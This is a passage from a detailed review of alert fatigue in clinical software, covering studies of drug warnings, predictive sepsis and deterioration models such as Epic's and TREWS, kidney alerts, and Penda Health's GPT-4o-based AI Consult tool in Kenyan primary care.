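H(next) = H(now) + α × (a − H(now))

H is the strength of the habit and starts at zero. The value of a is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. If α is 0.1, one dismissal raises H to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19, while acting on an alert cuts H by a tenth. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The analysis compared each physician with themselves, so the result does not merely reflect some doctors dismissing every alert.

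But H is only a weighted record of past dismissals. A doctor who correctly decides that a patient needs the catheter and dismisses the alert on each of ten visits to the patient's chart will have a high H without any lapse of attention. The response times are also hard to interpret, because acting on the alert stopped it, so the physicians who reached a 60th alert were disproportionately those who had kept dismissing it. The study doesn't show how often these quick, repeated dismissals were mistakes.

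Few other studies can help, because researchers rarely follow the same system for long. Newton and colleagues excluded 196 papers from their review of hospital studies because they did not report how long the system had been in use when the data were collected.

### What happened when hospitals added or removed alerts

The best evidence for overload comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) health system, where one alert stayed the same while the number of others grew. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied this alert, a passive display that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. Physicians could use it to record a diagnosis, open guidance or confirm that they had dealt with the result. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months.

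Physicians used the depression display at 50% to 60% of visits for more than a year, with little change. This doesn't fit well with desensitization, which should have reduced use as they saw the display repeatedly. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts at the same visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Use of the display then fell gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown.

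The researchers also counted how many alerts of any kind, apart from drug warnings, each physician had seen in the previous 90 days:

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted probability of using the depression display |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125–333 | 42% |
| 334–720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Other alerts at the same visit had a smaller effect, reducing the probability from 35% with none to 30% with three or more. Recent experience seems to matter more than the number of alerts at a visit, possibly because physicians form a general opinion of alerts and apply it even to an alert whose relevance has not changed.

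The link between exposure and response remained when Murad and colleagues compared each physician's responses at different levels of exposure. But the model did not adjust for the date, so other changes after mid-2019 could explain part of the fall in responses. A physician could also have treated a patient's depression without clicking on the display.

Doctors at a hospital in Seoul also gradually overrode more alerts. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million drug alerts, shown as text beside the order, from the first 18 months of a new record system. The override rate began to rise around month 12, too late for a six-month study to detect, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first year. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. The alert rate also rose, so the study cannot separate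 the effect of time from the effect of volume.

If too many alerts cause overrides, removing some should lead clinicians to override fewer of the rest, but override rates are a poor way to check. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts. If pharmacists override 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behaviour.

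### Dismissal as a judgment about the alert

Some of the New York results suggest that clinicians made decisions about alerts and stuck to them. Clinicians overrode 88% of the repeats of a reminder for the same patient when they had overridden the first one, and 52% when they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Repetition alone would not produce such a large gap, although some of the gap must reflect clinicians who accept or override most alerts.

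Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, even though both groups used the same software. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may learn more from the warnings because they have less training in pharmacology. Both groups accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings, so the comparison depends on a small number of accepted warnings.

The Seoul physicians in Park and colleagues' study were usually right to ignore an alert, but being right about most alerts did not help them recognize the alerts they should have followed.

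Ancker and colleagues mention a possible reason for this, called probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. In the earlier example, 16 of 114 alerts (14%) were correct, so a clinician who did this would respond to 14% of the alerts. Without help picking out the correct ones, the clinician would act on only about two of the 16, and most of the sick patients would go unnoticed.

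In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians called alerts helpful, yet 55% admitted dismissing them unread. The hospital then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts had little effect on prescribing, but it does not show whether physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

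Clinicians' stated reasons do not always point to irrelevance. In *Provider Interaction With an Electronic Health Record Notification*, Ma, Lowe and colleagues (2023) studied a prompt at six Duke University clinics to discuss future care with older or seriously ill patients. Among 658 comments explaining why a clinician had not done so, 51% mentioned lack of time and only 6% said that the discussion was inappropriate for the patient. Because a single clinician wrote 332 of the comments, these percentages are not strong evidence for overload.

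### Fatigue as junior doctors describe it

Logs cannot show what a doctor was thinking. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews conducted in 2024 and 2025 with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. All were affected to some degree, but none described being tired of every alert. Fatigue depended on the type of alert, the time of day and how busy the shift was. One doctor said that it came "in waves" as tasks built up, a pattern that a count of visits per year would miss.

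The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all. At other times they recognized it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which many considered efficient rather than tiring. They did find it tiring when an alert took effort to interpret. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may therefore feel much less fatigue than one who responds slowly.

This helps explain why some doctors reported less fatigue, or none, from alerts that were too poor to rely on. Doctors who expect nothing from an alert spend no effort on it and are not disappointed when it is wrong.

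The interviews give some support to all three explanations. Doctors minded the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once. One described becoming more careful after a mistake and then slipping back into clicking "yes, yes, yes", which sounds like desensitization. Others learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues, which none of the three explanations covers. A new doctor can therefore start out ignoring alerts without having received many.

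### If AI alerts are more accurate but more numerous

Suppose a clinic's rules produce 100 alerts a week, of which 10 are correct. It adds an AI system that produces another 50, of which 20 are correct. Clinicians now get half as many alerts again, and the share that are correct doubles from 10% to 20%. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Response to the AI's alerts | Response to the older alerts |
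|---|---|---|
| Overload | Lower than their accuracy deserves, especially at busy times | Falls |
| Desensitization | High at first, then fades even if accuracy holds | Unaffected by the AI |
| Judgment, if clinicians can tell the two apart | Settles well above the response to older alerts | Unchanged |
| Judgment, if they cannot | Held down by the older alerts' reputation | Rises slightly |

The UCLA results favour the first row, since physicians used an unchanged display less after other alerts increased. But Murad and colleagues did not measure how accurate the added alerts were, and accurate ones might have reduced the display's use less.

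The AI could be worth having even if it overloads clinicians. Suppose the extra alerts halve clinicians' response to every correct alert, from 40% to 20%, which is about the gap between the least and most exposed physicians at UCLA. Clinicians would go from acting on four correct alerts a week to acting on six, four from the AI and two from the older rules. More patients would benefit overall, but two a week would lose the protection of the older alerts.

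If judgment is the main influence, greater accuracy brings a different risk, that doctors will accept alerts automatically. The interviewers of the junior doctors in Australia suggest this might happen with AI alerts because they are usually right, though as far as the interviewers knew, these doctors had used only rule-based alerts. A doctor who now recognizes an alert by its title and dismisses it unread could learn to accept one just as quickly, even when it is wrong.

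## Predictive alerts for sepsis and deterioration

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids can save a patient's life, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or a fever, are common among hospital patients and often have other causes. Many hospitals therefore use models that estimate each patient's risk of sepsis from the health record and alert staff when that risk is high. Other models predict deterioration, a decline that may end in intensive care, cardiac arrest or death.

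Because these models learn from data, hospitals hoped they would be more selective than the fixed rules behind drug warnings. Clinicians have largely ignored the alerts from some models, while the use of others has coincided with lower death rates.

### How a model produces an alert

Developers start with the records of past patients and label each one as having had sepsis or not. An algorithm then finds the measurements that best separate the two groups. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health record company Epic Systems released in 2018, used logistic regression. This method multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

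risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x values are the patient's measurements and the b values are the weights. In an invented example, a patient with no warning signs has a z of −4, which gives a risk of 1.8%. If a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a high white cell count each add 1, z rises to −1 and the risk to 27%. The real model's inputs included demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

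The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Trees can pick up combinations, such as a fast pulse that matters more when blood pressure is low. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic began with 900 candidate variables and ended with 66 features. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

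The hospital sets the score at which an alert appears. Lowering this threshold catches more sick patients but also produces more false alerts. The hospital also decides who receives the alert and how soon it can appear again for the same patient.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it at the time. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, yet it flagged only a third of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who assessed each patient once, at the first alert, would have had to assess eight to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients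 at every high score, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. MedCity News (2021) incorrectly reported the figure as the share of patients the model classified correctly.

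The alerts were of some use, since the model flagged 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics promptly. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became ill.

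Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the order comes too late to help. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives the model's accuracy as 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. (These are probably areas under the curve, since the model missed two-thirds of cases.)

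According to the same commentary, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. This looks like severe alert fatigue, though ignoring most of the alerts did little harm if they were as poor as those at Michigan.

In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using the second version and more than 100 still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the new model to its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

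| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 21 |

At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the first version developed sepsis, so the new model is roughly twice as precise. Hospitals should not copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases.

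According to the published figures, the new model would flag about 19% of Michigan's patients, about the same share as the old one did in 2021, but it would catch 60% of those with sepsis instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the later study included emergency visits. A nurse at Michigan might still receive as many alerts as before, even though the alerts have improved. In the first hour, the model also gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

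The new model may look more accurate than it is if clinicians follow its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic if the record showed signs of organ failure along with a culture and antibiotics. A false alert could lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, and the alert could then count as correct. The researchers recognize this risk. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels after the switch to the new model, which suggests that the switch did not add many such cases. But the old model was already sending alerts before the switch, so the earlier rates may have been inflated in the same way.

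### Counting and silencing repeated alerts

The number of false alerts depends heavily on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version in shadow mode on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, without tuning it to local patients. The model raised six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalization once, and 24 for every true one when they checked it every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

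The ratio rises because a patient who never develops sepsis can have a high score for hours. Clinicians' experience will be closer to the second figure unless the hospital silences repeat alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing each patient's alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Silencing can also hide an important warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered an early alert that counted as false, and the silence then blocked new alerts during the hours when they would have been most useful.

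The simulation probably overstates the harm. It counted an alert ten hours before sepsis as false, but that alert might still have prompted a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Whether the lack of later alerts matters depends on whether anyone acted on the first one, which a study in shadow mode cannot show.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals. The alert led to a page showing the model's analysis, where the clinician recorded whether the patient appeared to have sepsis. Over two years, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits (about 7%) and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours.

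The 73% is a share of all alerts, so clinicians evaluated about one in six only later. They still responded far more often than to Epic's first model, whose alerts they acknowledged 13% of the time, though acknowledging an alert may not mean the same as evaluating it. TREWS accounts for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. At one hospital, at clinicians' request, it also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This reduced false alerts but probably delayed some true ones.

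Of the alerts they evaluated, clinicians confirmed 71% of those for patients who met the sepsis criteria that researchers later applied to their records, and about a quarter of those for patients who did not. Because false alerts were much more common than true ones, about half of the 10,644 confirmations were for patients who did not meet the criteria.

Some of these confirmations were probably reasonable at the time, and the criteria may have missed real cases. Others may have resulted from automation bias, where clinicians prescribed unnecessary antibiotics because the software flagged sepsis. The Johns Hopkins researchers had no good measure of overprescribing, so a high response rate alone does not show that clinicians used the alerts well.

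The data give some support to overload as a cause of alert fatigue. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. But clinicians who had recently evaluated a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to respond promptly to the next one, the opposite of what we would expect from desensitization, though they may have been people who liked the system.

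Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality, adjusted for severity of illness, was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of about 19%.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it cannot show how many would have died without TREWS. Cases with prompt and late responses also differed in more than response time. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked typical symptoms or had complicated acute illnesses, and these patients may be more likely to die however quickly staff respond. A short-staffed ward may answer alerts late and also provide worse care. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the record. The 2026 commentary calls this work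 a trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients or hospitals to use TREWS.

### Sending alerts to a rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sent deterioration alerts directly to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to the bedside when a patient outside intensive care gets worse. The alerts used the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), which predicts whether a patient will need the team, move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die.

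*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a model that updates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 variables and assigns a green, yellow or red band. A score above 60 is red and triggers a message to the rapid response team's phones. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the message includes the main reason for the alert. The software suppresses the alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

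Nahass and colleagues (2026) compared outcomes for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the system's introduction. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams were active in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82). The raw percentages imply a drop of about 24%, so some of the improvement probably came from treating patients who were less likely to die. Adjustment may not remove all of this effect. For example, if nurses recorded vital signs more often once the score was in use, the model might have placed more patients with brief, mild problems in the red band, which would lower the band's death rate without preventing any deaths.

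The improvement also seems too large for the phone alerts alone to explain. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had a rapid response call and 4.5 fewer ended in death. If the extra calls explained the whole difference, about one in three of them would have prevented a death, and few bedside visits could be that effective. RWJBarnabas Health itself credits staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the messages to the team. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that early evaluation prevents unnecessary intensive care, although Pennic writes that this study did.

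Researchers at Stanford evaluated Epic Deterioration Index alerts that went to both ward nurses and physicians, who then discussed the patient together. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* compares patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert, so the comparison gives better evidence of the alert's effect than a before-and-after study would. The rate of care escalations, which included rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests, was about 10 percentage points lower just above the threshold (confidence interval 1 to 20 points). This result applies only to patients near the threshold.

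The two hospital systems also treated rapid response calls differently. Stanford's researchers counted a call as a bad outcome that earlier attention might prevent, while RWJBarnabas wanted more calls. A count of calls can't show whether a particular call was necessary, so deaths are a better measure for comparing the two approaches.

### A coloured icon on the patient list

The strongest evidence that a predictive system can reduce deaths comes from CONCERN, which uses a passive display. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly change, and they respond by checking the patient more often and writing extra notes. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, the first screen clinicians see after logging in. Clinicians can double-click the icon for details or ignore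 it.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year at each of two US health systems and included 60,893 hospital stays. Patients on units with the icon had a 36% lower adjusted risk of death. They were also slightly less likely to develop sepsis, and 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

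The analysis counted 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 in 27,869 without it, a difference of about four deaths per 1,000 stays. It followed each patient only until the first serious event. If someone moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later, the analysis counted the transfer and not the death. Because the icon led to more transfers, this rule may have excluded more deaths from the icon group's count.

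The researchers also excluded patients who had chosen comfort care or declined resuscitation before any of the outcomes occurred. If the icon prompted earlier conversations about these choices, it could have led to some of the patients most likely to die being excluded from the analysis. Randomization still makes this better evidence than the before-and-after results from New Jersey, but the true reduction in deaths may be smaller than 36%.

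The CONCERN icon worked even though clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial of suicide screening rarely acted on an icon alone. One likely reason is that a patient's whole team could see the CONCERN icon repeatedly during a shift. A nurse who was already worried could also use a red icon to persuade a doctor to come. At Vanderbilt, a single clinician had to notice the icon during a short clinic visit and begin a task unrelated to its purpose.

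CONCERN could become less accurate if staff trusted it too much. A nurse who saw a green icon might check the patient less often, and the model would then have less evidence of concern. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Hospitals that use it should therefore track how often nurses check patients with green icons.

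### Accurate kidney alerts that did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it with a fixed rule that triggers an alert when blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rises by a set amount. Nearly every alert is correct because the rise is part of the condition's definition.

Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to an alert group or a usual-care group. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group.

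The reason for the extra deaths is unclear. Small subgroups can differ by chance, but the gap was large enough to make chance alone an unlikely explanation. Even an accurate alert can hurt patients if doctors respond to it with harmful tests or treatments. That may have happened at these hospitals, where doctors may also have had less access to kidney specialists.

Other trials also found little benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, with about 1,200 patients in each group, in which alerts did not change outcomes, the number of specialist consultations or the use of harmful drugs. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not reduce deaths, but fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse, and doctors consulted kidney specialists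 and used dialysis more often.

Research on kidney alerts is also a reason to read results from sepsis and deterioration models cautiously. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* cites ten non-randomized studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomized trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm. The non-randomized studies alone would have given hospitals good reason to think the alerts worked.

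*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts. This is encouraging, but the true effect could be smaller if the estimate depends on comparisons without randomization. Many evaluations of predictive models do not measure patient outcomes. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it.

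### Why some systems did better than others

Accuracy probably helps explain why clinicians answered TREWS and ignored the first Epic model. About a quarter of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis, twice the share among those the Epic model flagged at Michigan. But accuracy is a poor guide to whether patients benefit. The kidney alerts were almost always correct but did not reduce deaths. The EDI predicts deterioration slightly less well than the National Early Warning Score, an older checklist that nurses can add up by hand. Across 362,926 hospital stays, the area under the curve was 0.81 for the EDI and 0.83 for the older score.

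Who receives the alert may matter more. A ward doctor who gets an EDI alert must fit it in among other tasks, whereas responding to such calls is the rapid response team's job. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, nurses in a remote office reviewed each alert before contacting a hospital's team. This spares ward staff some interruptions but moves the work to people whose time is also limited. No trial has randomly assigned alerts from the same model to different recipients, so the advantage of a dedicated team is plausible but has not been tested directly. CONCERN shows that a dedicated team is not essential.

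Suppression rules reduce the number of alerts, but some are more likely than others to hide a problem that staff have missed. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) silences deterioration alerts for six hours after each notification, whether or not anyone has responded. Most of the rules at RWJBarnabas carry less of this risk because they check for signs that staff are already dealing with the patient, such as a recent call to the response team. The exception is the rule that suppresses an alert after a recent sepsis alert, which might also have gone unanswered.

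Alerts are also more useful when clinicians can act on them. A doctor who suspects sepsis can order cultures and antibiotics, and a response team can examine and treat a deteriorating patient. Kidney injury has fewer effective treatments, and creatinine often rises only after the damage has started. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* suggests that kidney alerts work better when combined with a set of recommended steps and staff training.

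Wilson's team later tested a more specific alert, which advised doctors to stop particular drugs (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). Doctors stopped somewhat more of these drugs, but the combined rate of worsening kidney injury, dialysis and death did not fall significantly.

### Effects on other alerts

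None of these studies reports whether clinicians responded more or less often to drug warnings or other existing alerts after the new system began. The Johns Hopkins finding about busy days concerns only responses to TREWS. Mortality could fall even if the new system caused some harm elsewhere, because a small rise in missed allergy warnings would be hard to detect in a hospital's overall death rate.

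The risk probably depends on the alert's design. Alerts sent to a response team's phones should have little effect on how a ward doctor reads drug warnings, and an icon does not require a click. The Epic Sepsis Model is a greater concern where it sends frequent, mostly false alerts to doctors who also receive the drug warnings.

Hospitals could investigate this with data they already have. The CONCERN researchers, for example, could compare how often clinicians responded appropriately to serious drug warnings on the 37 units that had the icon and the 37 that did not.

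## Language model alerts in Kenyan primary care

A sepsis model checks for one condition, but a large language model can comment on anything in a patient's notes. It can therefore catch more mistakes, but it can also interrupt clinicians more often. The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to such comments comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

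Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and then spent a year as a supervised intern. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no specialist to ask. Since 2024 they have had AI Consult, a tool in Penda's EHR that sends a patient's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and displays the model's comments. (GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models are considerably more capable.)

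### Advice on request

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. This avoided interruptions, but clinicians had to suspect that they needed help. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they saved the tool for complex or unclear cases, so it could not help when a clinician was confident but wrong. Others were put off when it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

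In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had clicked the button. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in the notes in response to the advice. Health workers responded more at two Nigerian clinics described in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. They drafted a care plan for each patient, read an LLM's feedback, and then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients.

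The Kenyan panel judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58%). The clinician's own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and clinicians used the AI's advice to reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Clinicians therefore seemed to adopt harmful advice more often than they used advice to reduce risk.

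The comparison is less damning than it looks. Agweyu and colleagues audited the responses with major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by leaving the notes alone, but had to change them to adopt helpful advice. Someone who never read the AI's comments would therefore appear to accept the harmful ones and reject the helpful ones.

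Reviewers also differed over what counts as harmful. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an earlier audit in which Penda's own staff reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe responses. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by the staff's standard, the audit would almost certainly have found some.

### Triggers, colours and a loop of pop-ups

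The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without being asked. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
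- Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Yellow messages can also lead to a diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow message prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

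Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it. Calling the model after each field solved this problem but produced many more responses. In the study described below, clinicians received about 155,000 responses in 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit, including green ticks.

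The new triggers could also cause repeated red alerts. If a red pop-up about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, the clinician had to leave the notes to acknowledge it. The software then treated the notes as finished and sent them to the model, which could return another red alert because they were incomplete. Acknowledging that alert could start the cycle again. Penda found the fault in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering the model.

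AI Consult does not produce a score that can be cut off at a chosen number, as a sepsis model does. Penda instead wrote the thresholds into the prompt, the instructions that accompany each patient's notes, by defining each colour and giving examples. One example showed that missing vital signs should trigger a red alert. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much more detailed notes than Penda's clinicians usually wrote, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

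Two other changes reduced waiting. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been pausing in case an alert was coming. It also rewrote the software after finding that responses slowed when many clinicians used it at once, and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the 57 clinicians who had the tool with the 49 who did not. OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors who rated the care. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visit counts for its two groups add up to 39,579.

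The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool, and the 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | From 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
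| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

These are relative reductions. After 1 March, the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. The doctors' standard was strict, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa was only 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit, so it is unlikely to explain the reduction.

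A more serious problem is that the doctors could judge only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always told patients when to come back, but started writing it down because of an alert, would have received a better rating for the same care. Longer notes can't easily explain the whole result, because the doctors also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the group with the tool.

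The tool did not clearly benefit patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

### Alerts "left in red"

To measure whether clinicians acted on alerts, Penda counted visits "left in red", where the model's last response about at least one part of the visit was red. If a clinician changes a prescription after a red alert, the model reads the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert and changes nothing, the visit stays red.

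The tool also ran in shadow mode for clinicians in the comparison group, so Korom and colleagues could count how many of those clinicians' visits would have ended with a red alert. The difference between the groups shows how much the alerts changed the notes.

At first the alerts had little effect. Clinicians who saw them and clinicians who didn't both left between 35% and 40% of visits in red. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good. They then recruited respected colleagues at each clinic to explain the tool and coach others every week. They also showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers', which surprised many of them. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% with the tool and was still 40% without it.

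Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda was also fixing the slow responses, and red alerts did not appear reliably. Some of the early alerts that clinicians seemed to ignore may have arrived too late or not at all. The repairs and the coaching came so close together that the study cannot separate their effects.

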